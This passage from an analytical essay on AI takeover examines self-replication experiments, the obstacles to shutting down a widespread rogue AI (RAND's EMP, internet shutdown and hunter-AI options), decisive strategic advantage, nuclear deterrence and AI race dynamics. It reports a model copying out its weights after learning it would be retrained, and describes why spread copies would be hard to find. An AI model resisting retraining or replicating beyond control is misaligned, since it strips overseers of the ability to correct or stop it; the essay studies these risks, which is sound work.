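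In Palisade's experiments, the models were following instructions. By late 2025, UK AISI had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate, although some experiments have provoked similar behaviour. Air and colleagues describe one in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Even if models had no motive to spread, that would be only partly reassuring, because a criminal or a government could tell one to do so.

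Some developers now give replication less weight when deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic removed it in 2026 from the capabilities that trigger one of its stricter sets of safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay releases.

### Social acumen

Critch and Krueger illustrate the power of language with the Holocaust, which they attribute largely to one man's influential words at a time of geopolitical unrest. But Hitler also commanded a party, a police force and an army, and countries he had not persuaded defeated him, though only after his regime had murdered millions of people. The example is strong evidence that persuasion can help cause a catastrophe, but much weaker evidence that it can make one unstoppable.

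Prepotence is harder still to achieve through manipulation, because a prepotent system has to withstand unanimous opposition. Power that rested only on people's belief in the system would vanish as soon as they all agreed to stop it. Manipulation would therefore have to give the system power that lasts after people change their minds. For instance, people might hand over weapons and factories that they could not retake, or the system might keep breaking up every coalition against it, as in the scenario Critch described to the Future of Life Institute.

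UK AISI reports that models have become more persuasive and that people increasingly use them to research political issues. More than a third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support or social interaction. AI therefore has many opportunities to influence people, but someone who asks a chatbot about a party's tax policy has not given up any control. UK AISI also finds that people increasingly entrust AI agents with high-stakes tasks, such as transferring assets. This is closer to the gradual route that Critch and Krueger have in mind, although the owner can usually withdraw the agent's access.

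Persuading a nation also differs from persuading individuals because governments divide authority among many officials, who can check one another's decisions, and rival groups would use AI to argue the opposite case. These protections could fail if everyone relied on the same system for advice, or if several systems promoted the same position. Tests of individual conversations cannot show whether the protections would fail, even if they measure a large effect.

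### What a shutdown would take

Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warned in a Guardian interview quoted by Futurism that people may soon be unable to shut down a rogue AI, since copies of it could be running on thousands of machines worldwide. The number of copies alone wouldn't make shutdown impossible, because each machine would have an owner and a power supply. People acting together could switch the machines off if they knew which ones were running copies, or if they were willing to switch off every computer that might be running one.

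Finding the copies could be difficult. In the Palisade experiments, they produced visible signs, such as large file transfers and heavy use of graphics processors, but so do ordinary AI companies. The copies also installed themselves in different ways, so defenders could not search for a single pattern. Cutting all power would stop the running copies but not delete the stored ones, which might start again when the power returned. People would have to erase or isolate every storage device that might hold a copy, or keep watch for a long time afterwards.

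Vermeer's RAND study examines three options the United States could use alone, at short notice, against a rogue AI that had spread or was about to spread around the world.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the resulting electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. A single explosion produces a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land would therefore take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them while the atmosphere recovered. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, so the data centres might survive while the electricity grid that people rely on failed. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer concludes that this option may not be viable.

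Shutting down the internet would be less violent but hard to complete. Vermeer thinks the easier approach might be to disable the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers are based in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI could use numerical addresses directly. Stopping the large companies that route traffic would be more effective, but most of them are probably outside the United States. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, though satellites and private cables would still carry some. In each case the AI would remain on the machines it already occupied, and people would have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

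Vermeer thinks AI tools are relatively more likely to work, though he calls them highly speculative. One kind would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Another would hunt down and delete the rogue AI's copies. Defenders could run such a hunter on entire data centres, while the rogue AI might have only the machines it could break into. But tight human control might constrain the hunter too much for it to win, and giving it enough freedom might let it escape control itself.

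Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution. This is a problem for any government that hopes to act alone, but it does not establish that such an AI would be prepotent. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres, and plans that would first require lengthy negotiations with other countries. Critch and Krueger's definition assumes that everyone already agrees, so nobody would retaliate and the companies that run the internet would help to turn it off. Vermeer estimates that physically disconnecting the exchange points would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites. A united humanity could easily supply that many people, although organising the work would be very hard for a single government.

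Governments would first have to agree on what was happening. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials facing a global cyberattack. About a week into the scenario, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure for unknown reasons. Working out who or what was responsible was a key need, because the international response depended on it. At the speed Palisade measured, an AI system could replicate more than 150 times in succession in a week, although a real system might run out of suitable computers much sooner.

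### Unable or unwilling

People might fail to stop a widespread AI system because no available action would work, or because they were unwilling to make the sacrifices that stopping it would require. Negotiation and preparation can make people more willing to act, but if no available action would work, the only remedies are finding a new countermeasure in time or not deploying the system in the first place.

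Most of the obstacles to a shutdown today come from the damage it would do and the difficulty of coordinating it. Shutting down the internet without preparation would disrupt payments, emergency services and the control of power and water supplies. Some people would die, but humanity would almost certainly survive. Losing the electricity grid for months would be far worse, and Vermeer argues that it could help the AI, since people would need computers and power to keep fighting it.

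A simple calculation shows why people might hesitate. Let *p* be the probability that the system will cause a catastrophe if nobody intervenes, and *L* the harm that the catastrophe would do. Let *C* be the harm done by the shutdown, and *e* the fraction of the risk that the shutdown would remove. The shutdown is worthwhile if

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a shutdown would do a tenth as much harm as the catastrophe and would halve the catastrophe's probability. It would then be worthwhile only if that probability were above 20% without a shutdown. People who also count the loss of future generations would judge the catastrophe much more harmful and accept a shutdown at a lower probability.

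While a system runs in one data centre, cutting its power would probably stop it and cause little disruption, but there may be little evidence that it is dangerous. By the time the evidence is convincing, the system may have spread so widely that a shutdown would be far more disruptive and remove less of the risk. A government that profits from the system may also refuse to take part in a shutdown at any stage. People who were at first unwilling to stop the system could therefore become unable to, without ever having decided to keep it.

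A shutdown would do less harm if hospitals, water companies and electricity grids could run for weeks without the internet, and agreements made in advance between governments would make it faster. Better defences might also make a shutdown unnecessary. The essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses another RAND paper, which gives an optimistic assessment of whether engineers can design practical safeguards to protect US infrastructure against attacks from a future superintelligence. The essay points out that such defences would protect people even if the superintelligence were obeying a criminal, a rogue state or a company that was trying to take over. Confining one system at its source would not protect people from somebody else's system.

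## Decisive strategic advantage: power over rivals

A criminal, company or state that tried to take over the world with AI would need to overpower only other people. Its victims would be no safer if its own staff could switch the system off. Such an actor would need what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages great enough to achieve complete world domination. The definition is about ability, so an actor can have the advantage without ever using it.

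An actor that used a decisive strategic advantage might create a *singleton*, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. It could be a dictator, a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A singleton can therefore form without anyone gaining a decisive strategic advantage, for instance if countries agree to unite.

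Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thinks a singleton could end arms races and solve other problems that independent states cannot. But if a singleton became tyrannical or stagnant, its people could not emigrate and no other state could overtake it or intervene, as can happen when one state among many goes bad.

Some later writers also require the advantage to last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. A state that could conquer the world this year but not in five years would meet Bostrom's definition but fail this one. Its rivals would also behave differently if its advantage were temporary, since they could hope to wait it out.

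### Control and prepotence

An advantage over rivals and prepotence can occur together or separately.

| Situation | Example | Prepotent? | Does a person or group have a decisive strategic advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prepotent system under someone's control | Self-expanding factories that a company can steer but nobody can stop | Yes | Yes, if steering them is enough to dominate everyone else |
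| A prepotent system under nobody's control | The same factories after they stop responding to the company | Yes | No |
| An advantage that rests on a stoppable technology | AI-designed weapons that can disarm every rival and that their owner can switch off | No | Yes |
| Neither | A chatbot that outsells its competitors | No | No |

A company that could steer the factories but not halt them would have power over everyone else without full control of its own machines. If the factories stopped responding to the company, no human would have a decisive strategic advantage, although the system itself might if it pursued its own goals.

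Weapons that their owner can switch off are not prepotent, but rivals could not force the owner to do so. A regulator who looked only for prepotent systems would overlook the danger these weapons pose to rivals.

Writers on the subject often assume that somebody would control superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that "whoever controls superintelligence" would quite possibly be powerful enough to seize control from forces that lacked it. His claim may be true, but it would apply to nobody if people cannot control superintelligence.

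### The argument for domination

Amadori and colleagues give the name "dominance doctrine" to the belief that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. The argument for it needs five premises:

1. A large lead in AI gives the leader new weapons or much better strategy.
2. These defeat its rivals' defences, including their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.
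3. The rivals do not catch up or intervene in time.
4. The leader chooses to use its advantage.
5. The leader's AI obeys.

The leader could hold the advantage without choosing to use it, but the other four premises are all necessary. Someone who finds each of the five likely may still have reason to doubt the conclusion. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. These figures are illustrative, and a single event, such as an intelligence explosion, could make several premises much more likely at once.

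Aschenbrenner expects superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. He thinks a lead of months could be decisive, even against a rival with nuclear weapons, if AI progress became fast enough. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested in 2025 that a country with the world's only superintelligence might overpower its rivals as the conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs.

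Readers argued over the same comparison beneath Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary of Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage. One reader pointed out that a few hundred Spaniards had twice conquered a large empire, in Mexico and in Peru. Others replied that diseases, hostages and many local allies had helped the Spaniards. Years later Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between humans. This is a fair point, but it makes the outcome depend on politics as well as technology. Many of the Spaniards' allies did not foresee what would follow, whereas governments today are already discussing the danger of AI domination.

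### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. This is the closest case in modern history to the situation that the dominance argument describes.

The United States had only a few bombs in the first year and had to deliver them by aircraft, because intercontinental missiles did not yet exist. One of Grace's readers thought that it could still have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another thought this unlikely. In 1941 and 1942 the Soviet Union had lost a great deal of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing capacity to the Germans, but had recovered. By 1945 it also had a strong air force and air defences, and it might have responded to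 the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe.

Nobody can test either account, but the monopoly did not let the United States dictate terms. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and the Americans and their allies supplied the city by air for almost a year instead of forcing the roads open. Soviet leaders would have believed a threat to use the bomb only if they thought the Americans would start another world war over Berlin.

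The United States also decided against using its weapons to stop anyone else from acquiring them. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the mathematician John von Neumann advocated a preventive nuclear war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell supported the idea at times. The American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, which would have given an international body control of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union refused, partly because its opponents had a majority in the United Nations. It then built its own bomb sooner than many Americans had expected, with the help of spies inside the American project.

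By the stricter definition, the monopoly was clearly not a decisive strategic advantage, because it lasted only four years. By Bostrom's definition, the answer depends on how a war would have ended. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group within the project would have found it hard to do so, which is relevant to concerns about a single company or laboratory.

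The case has limits as a guide to AI. Unlike an atomic bomb, AI may extend its developers' lead by helping them design better AI. It may also have goals that lead it to disobey them, a risk the Americans did not face with the bomb.

### How large a lead would be enough?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that very advanced AI might dominate a world that had only today's AI, but doubt that it would dominate a rival slightly behind. People who favour racing seem to imagine some level of capability at which AI defeats everything below it, including AI from the level before. But if levels were numbered, an actor at level 30 might need its rivals to be at level 15 to dominate them, and a rival at level 29 might be able to defend itself.

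New designs also have to be manufactured. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who hold that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. A laboratory that designed the world's best drone would need factories to make millions of copies, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

In a contribution to Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a small team with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A reader objected that the team would have to defeat only the world's armies, not its whole economy. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold improvement, which would make the team's budget worth $1 trillion, would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought such a jump conceivable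 but unlikely. The estimate is a much weaker argument against domination by the United States or China, which already have large armies and large shares of the world's industry.

### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

To dominate a nuclear power, a state would have to remove that power's *second strike*, its ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still do unacceptable damage in return. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) regard this ability as central to why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave a current example in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours: the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, but the United States faces firm limits on what it can force Russia to do, because Russia can threaten to escalate.

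Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to prevent a second strike. A state could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the links between the rival's leaders and their forces, or shoot down any missiles the rival launched in return.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, and might find submarines that human analysts would miss. But defenders could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines from underwater loudspeakers. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough for a disarming attack. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. AI could search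 satellite images for these trucks far faster than people can, but defenders could hang netting over roads or build dummy launchers without advanced AI.

An attacker would have to find nearly all of a country's nuclear forces at once, since a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose the country has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99<sup>110</sup>, or about 33%. In practice the chances would not be independent, because one breakthrough in detection might expose every submarine, or one successful countermeasure might hide them all. The attacker could not resolve this uncertainty with a full rehearsal, because it would look like the start of a real attack.

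Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks on command systems are the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, and the hardest to assess. The American command system has more than 150 parts, and some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. Even a successful cyberattack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to launch if an attack has destroyed the country.

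A missile defence system might have to intercept hundreds of warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, all within half an hour and among cheap decoys. The United States is considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a port.

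Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that deterrence will probably survive, mainly because rivals would respond to each new threat. Lalwani makes an exception for very rapid AI progress, which might leave rivals no time to respond.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is less confident. He argues that disarming attacks have been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce. A state with a large lead could then afford radar and laser satellites to find submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles would also let it use smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks a disarming attack might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders more willing to order one.

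His argument depends on how much each side must spend to counter the other's weapons. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side with the missiles wins a spending contest. That side would lose if interceptors cost $100,000, but this would require a hundredfold saving. The tenfold saving that Pimpale forecasts would cut the price to $1 million, which would only make the two sides even, and cheap decoys could give the side with the missiles the advantage again.

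Even a tenfold saving would be difficult to achieve. Pimpale examines the accounts of two rocket-launch companies. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, administration and sales 21% to 22%, and making and launching the products 31% to 51%. If AI did all the research, administration and sales for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach ten, the companies would also have to cut the remaining costs, which include welders, technicians and materials, by roughly 70% to 80%. Some of this saving could come from suppliers. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can sell for more than $100,000, though its parts may cost a few thousand. Pimpale also expects larger savings in defence, where paperwork and security clearances raise prices. His forecast is possible, but the accounts do not establish it.

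Time matters as much as money. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. A rival working at that pace could not respond in time to a breakthrough that became a weapon in two years. But the leader would also have to build and launch its own satellites and interceptors, many of which its rivals could see. A lead in AI would therefore threaten deterrence far more if it sped up construction as well as design. Simple countermeasures, such as dummy launchers, might also give rivals time to build better ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures.

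Some formal models of the AI race assume that the problem of retaliation has already gone away. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the value of victory is greater than

*V*<sub>min</sub> = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*,

where *π* is the probability that the strike disarms the rival, *D* is the harm that follows if it fails, and *I* is the up-front cost. If we ignore *I* and set *π* at 90%, victory has to be worth at least a ninth as much as the harm of retaliation. If *π* is 10%, victory has to be worth nine times as much.

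The model then leaves retaliation out of the AI race because it assumes that whoever first has an aligned artificial general intelligence will dominate in every domain. But a rival's submarines would still be at sea when a laboratory finished training its AI. The winner of an AI race would therefore face the threat of retaliation as well, until it had built something that could neutralise them.

### What rivals could do in time

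Rivals might steal the leader's AI before its weapons were ready. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that the leading companies could not currently stop a determined state from doing this. Experts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 would protect against the top-priority operations of well-resourced states. Reaching level 4 or 5 would probably take much longer than a few months. A thief would still need enough computers and expertise to run and improve a stolen model.

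Rivals could also try sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that superintelligence could give one state a monopoly on power, so they expect other states to prevent it. They predict a standoff, *mutual assured AI malfunction*, in which each state holds back from a bid for superintelligence because it expects the others to sabotage its project. The sabotage would begin covertly, then escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres.

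Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such a standoff might buy time, but they doubt it would last. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers build dangerous AI without huge data centres that a rival could find and attack. If large projects became well protected against hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only remaining threat. A state might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a powerful system there. The standoff would also fail to deter a government that did not believe in it.

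It is hard to predict whether a state would go to war to stop a rival's AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds reason to doubt that it would, since the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But it also points out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. It argues that an attack would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Pimpale thinks that interference works only if it begins before the leader has trained sufficiently capable systems, so an attack at that point might come too late.

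The possibility of theft, sabotage and war lowers the expected reward for racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this with payoffs for one of two countries, and only the order of the payoffs matters.

| Outcome for one country | Payoff on the view that favours racing | Payoff after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objections |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
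| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the other country races | 0 | 0 |

On the view that favours racing, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 2 instead of the 3 it would get if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing together because it risks catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone because it might not lead to domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

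This is true only in the strict sense. With the revised numbers, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but still gets 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. So a government even slightly unsure that its rival would hold back would still race. It would hold back only if racing alone were worse than mutual restraint by enough to outweigh the fear of being left behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a country's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, which is why they put most of their hope in international agreements that each side can verify and enforce.

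### Choosing to use the advantage, and being obeyed

The leader might hold back even if it seemed able to win. Lalwani asks us to imagine telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to decide whether to believe it, and a mistake could kill millions of people. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive strategic advantage to form a singleton. One of her readers illustrated the difference with a gamble that offers even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed. The United States would probably have refused it in 1945, but an AI that cared only about the average outcome might accept.

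A leader might not have to fight. Pimpale argues that a state able to disarm its rivals could extract concessions from them without launching a missile. Aschenbrenner hopes that the United States will offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would leave China's internal affairs alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on the spread of the technology. China would have to trust the United States to keep its promises once nobody could enforce them.

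All of this assumes that the AI obeys. Amadori and colleagues identify this assumption as the main difference between people who expect the winner of the race to dominate and people who expect humanity to lose control and perhaps die out. Both groups expect rapid progress and enormously powerful systems, but disagree about whether anyone will be able to direct those systems.

Rapid progress makes the assumption harder to defend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that an intelligence explosion might give one developer a very large lead but would also leave it less time to check that each new system was safe. The faster its lead grows, the less likely the developer is to keep control of its systems. The argument for domination is therefore strongest at an intermediate speed, fast enough to leave rivals behind but slow enough for the leader to keep control, and nobody knows whether such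 a speed exists.

### Could a leader show restraint?

A mistaken belief that AI can give a state a decisive strategic advantage could start a war. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will make such an advantage possible, but they worry that other governments might attack the United States to stop it from gaining one. They therefore ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other states.

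A rival may not need complete reassurance to decide against a preventive war. It might doubt that the advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states. If the rival thinks each of these claims has a 50% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, it would estimate a 12.5% chance of destruction. Even if a war were certain to remove the danger, it would make sense only if destruction were more than eight times as bad as the war. If American promises lowered the last probability to 20%, the overall chance would fall to 5%, and destruction would have to be more than 20 times as bad as the war.

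A promise is believable only if the state gives something up to make it or would lose something by breaking it. Leaders who break a public promise may lose votes and allies, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant state would hardly need allies. Spending money now to demonstrate good intentions would not help much, because a state that planned to conquer its rivals would gladly spend as much to avoid an early war.

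Patell and Guest consider deposits more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. The host could destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. But a deposit that seems huge today might look trivial to a country that AI had made far richer, and an aggressive United States might try to seize the chips while attacking its rival.

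A stronger guarantee would make domination physically difficult. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with it, or engineers could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. Governments already fit nuclear weapons with locks that prevent unauthorised firing, although these restrain individuals and not the state. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably, and rivals would need proof that the United States had no secret data centre running a system without the restriction. Even a system that refused to design weapons might make discoveries that people could turn into weapons.

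Laws could add some protection, but lawmakers would have to write them with AI in mind. A bill that the US Congress considered in 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Such a law might not cover an attack with autonomous weapons, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

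A president who sincerely intended to show restraint could also leave office before the AI was ready, or come to want more power once domination was within reach. Patell and Guest propose combining many measures, since each is weak alone. They also suggest that the measures might not have to work forever, since rivals who expected to catch up within a few years would need to trust the leader only until then.

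## Whether a lead in AI grows or shrinks

Rivals can wait for a leader's advantage to disappear only if they are catching up, and whether they are depends on how we measure the lead. We can measure it as a *time lead*, which is how long a rival would take to reach the leader's present position, or as a *capability lead*, which is how much better the leader's systems are today. If progress speeds up, a rival that stays six months behind will fall further behind in capability.

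If capability doubles every *d* months, a lead of *m* months makes the leader 2<sup>*m*/*d*</sup> times as capable. The table applies this formula to a six-month lead. Its first two rows use UK AISI's estimates of the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete.

| Time for capability to double | Value of a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 8 months (UK AISI's estimate of November 2025) | 1.7 times |
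| 4.7 months (UK AISI's estimate of February 2026) | 2.4 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

These factors describe positions on a scale, and nobody knows how much power they correspond to. An AI that can complete tasks 64 times as long as its rival can might win every contest, or it might still fail at specific tasks, such as finding a submarine.

### Can gradual progress produce a dominant project?

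Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one competitor might pull ahead of its rivals even in a *soft takeoff*, a gradual rise of AI to abilities far beyond those of humans. Many people who expect gradual progress also expect rivals to stay roughly level. Kokotajlo started from Christiano's forecast that a soft takeoff would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, steamships with iron hulls had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of four months to three years might be enough during a takeoff.

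Kokotajlo thought a laboratory could keep its lead in AI because leaks and spying depend on people and so would not speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union, for example, took four years to match the American atomic bomb despite its spies. A laboratory could also live on its investors' money for several years instead of selling products that rivals could copy. He gave at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to dominate the world in this way.

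Some readers objected that a laboratory needs chips, electricity and data from the rest of the economy. If the economy is growing very fast, a laboratory that sells nothing will soon be poor compared with competitors that sell their inventions. It might avoid this by selling its AI's services while keeping the methods secret, much as Google lets people use its search engine without revealing the algorithms.

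Kokotajlo later found a more basic mistake in his argument. Suppose a laboratory has 90 secret discoveries and its rivals make 30 discoveries a year, so they will match it in three years. If AI then makes everyone's research ten times as fast, the rivals will make 300 a year and match it in less than four months. The laboratory would need 900 secret discoveries to keep its three-year lead. Faster progress therefore reduces the time lead a project needs, but it also reduces the time lead that a given number of secrets provides.

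A project that makes only a small share of the world's progress gains little from the acceleration. Kokotajlo still thought that one company could probably gain the ability to dominate if it did about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a multi-year takeoff. Christiano accepted that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

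Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, give two further reasons to expect several powerful projects if takeoff is slow. Companies that develop advanced AI would probably license it to others, and competitors would have time to improve their own systems.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed in blog posts about how much progress one project could make by itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) republished the posts.

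Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that owns tools for making better tools. It keeps its main improvements secret and uses each generation of tools to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was the team of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers in roughly this way. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought the team fell short because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

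Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor can pull ahead. Its lead tends to be larger if each win brings resources for the next round, if a few design choices determine quality, or if the first to arrive can easily seize something valuable. It tends to be smaller if competitors need one another's products, follow shared standards or learn one another's secrets. Hanson thought that farming and industry had produced less extreme winners than the origin of life, mainly because information had become much harder to contain.

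Yudkowsky thought these comparisons missed what would be new about AI. Natural selection produced cats and people, but its workings hardly changed. People then produced science and industry, using brains with the same basic structure as those of the first farmers. In both cases, a process of roughly constant power made better and better products. An AI that could redesign itself would improve the process as well as the products. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly, but if the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially.

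Yudkowsky did not expect every self-improving program to improve faster and faster. EURISKO, an early AI program that could revise its own rules, eventually stopped making progress. A compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a machine, does not keep getting faster when people run it on its own code. He expected progress to be flat below some threshold of ability and explosive above it. He admitted that his comparisons with evolution and human history could support only qualitative predictions at best.

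An explosion would put one project far ahead only if it were short compared with the project's time lead. Suppose the leader crosses Yudkowsky's threshold six months before anyone else. If the rise to superintelligence takes a week, every rival will still be below the threshold when it ends. If it takes five years, the nearest rival will begin its own rise six months after the leader does. We can learn little from Engelbart's failure about which is more likely, because his tools helped people think but could not invent anything themselves. Hanson's point about leaks is more relevant, since rivals can copy an invention whether a person or a machine made it. But copying takes time, so leaks would help rivals less during a very fast rise.

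### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country might also pull ahead without attacking anyone, by growing faster than everyone else for long enough. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) and calls his conclusions tentative. Two economies that grow at the same constant rate keep the same relative size. But if AI and robots could do all the work, a country could use its output to build more of them, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise as its economy grew. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

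In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to output. If *Y* is output and *k* is a constant, then d*Y*/d*t* = *kY*<sup>2</sup>, and the solution is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*),

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is output at the start. The table sets *k* at 0.01 and gives two countries starting outputs of 2 and 1.

| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
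|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The formula gives the leader infinite output at *t* = 50, so it must stop being realistic before then. In this example, the follower reaches every level of output exactly 50 units of time after the leader. The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's grows without limit only because growth speeds up.

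Davidson considers four objections, starting with trade. Countries that trade benefit from one another's growth, so the size of the whole trading bloc matters more than the size of each country. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it tried to outgrow everyone else alone, the others could trade among themselves and grow faster from their 75%. A country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce that much, and Davidson thinks a lead in AI could get the United States there alone, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. American output is now about a third of everyone else's. If that ratio rose eightfold, the United States would produce 8/11, or 73%, of world output, close to Davidson's own figure of about 70%.

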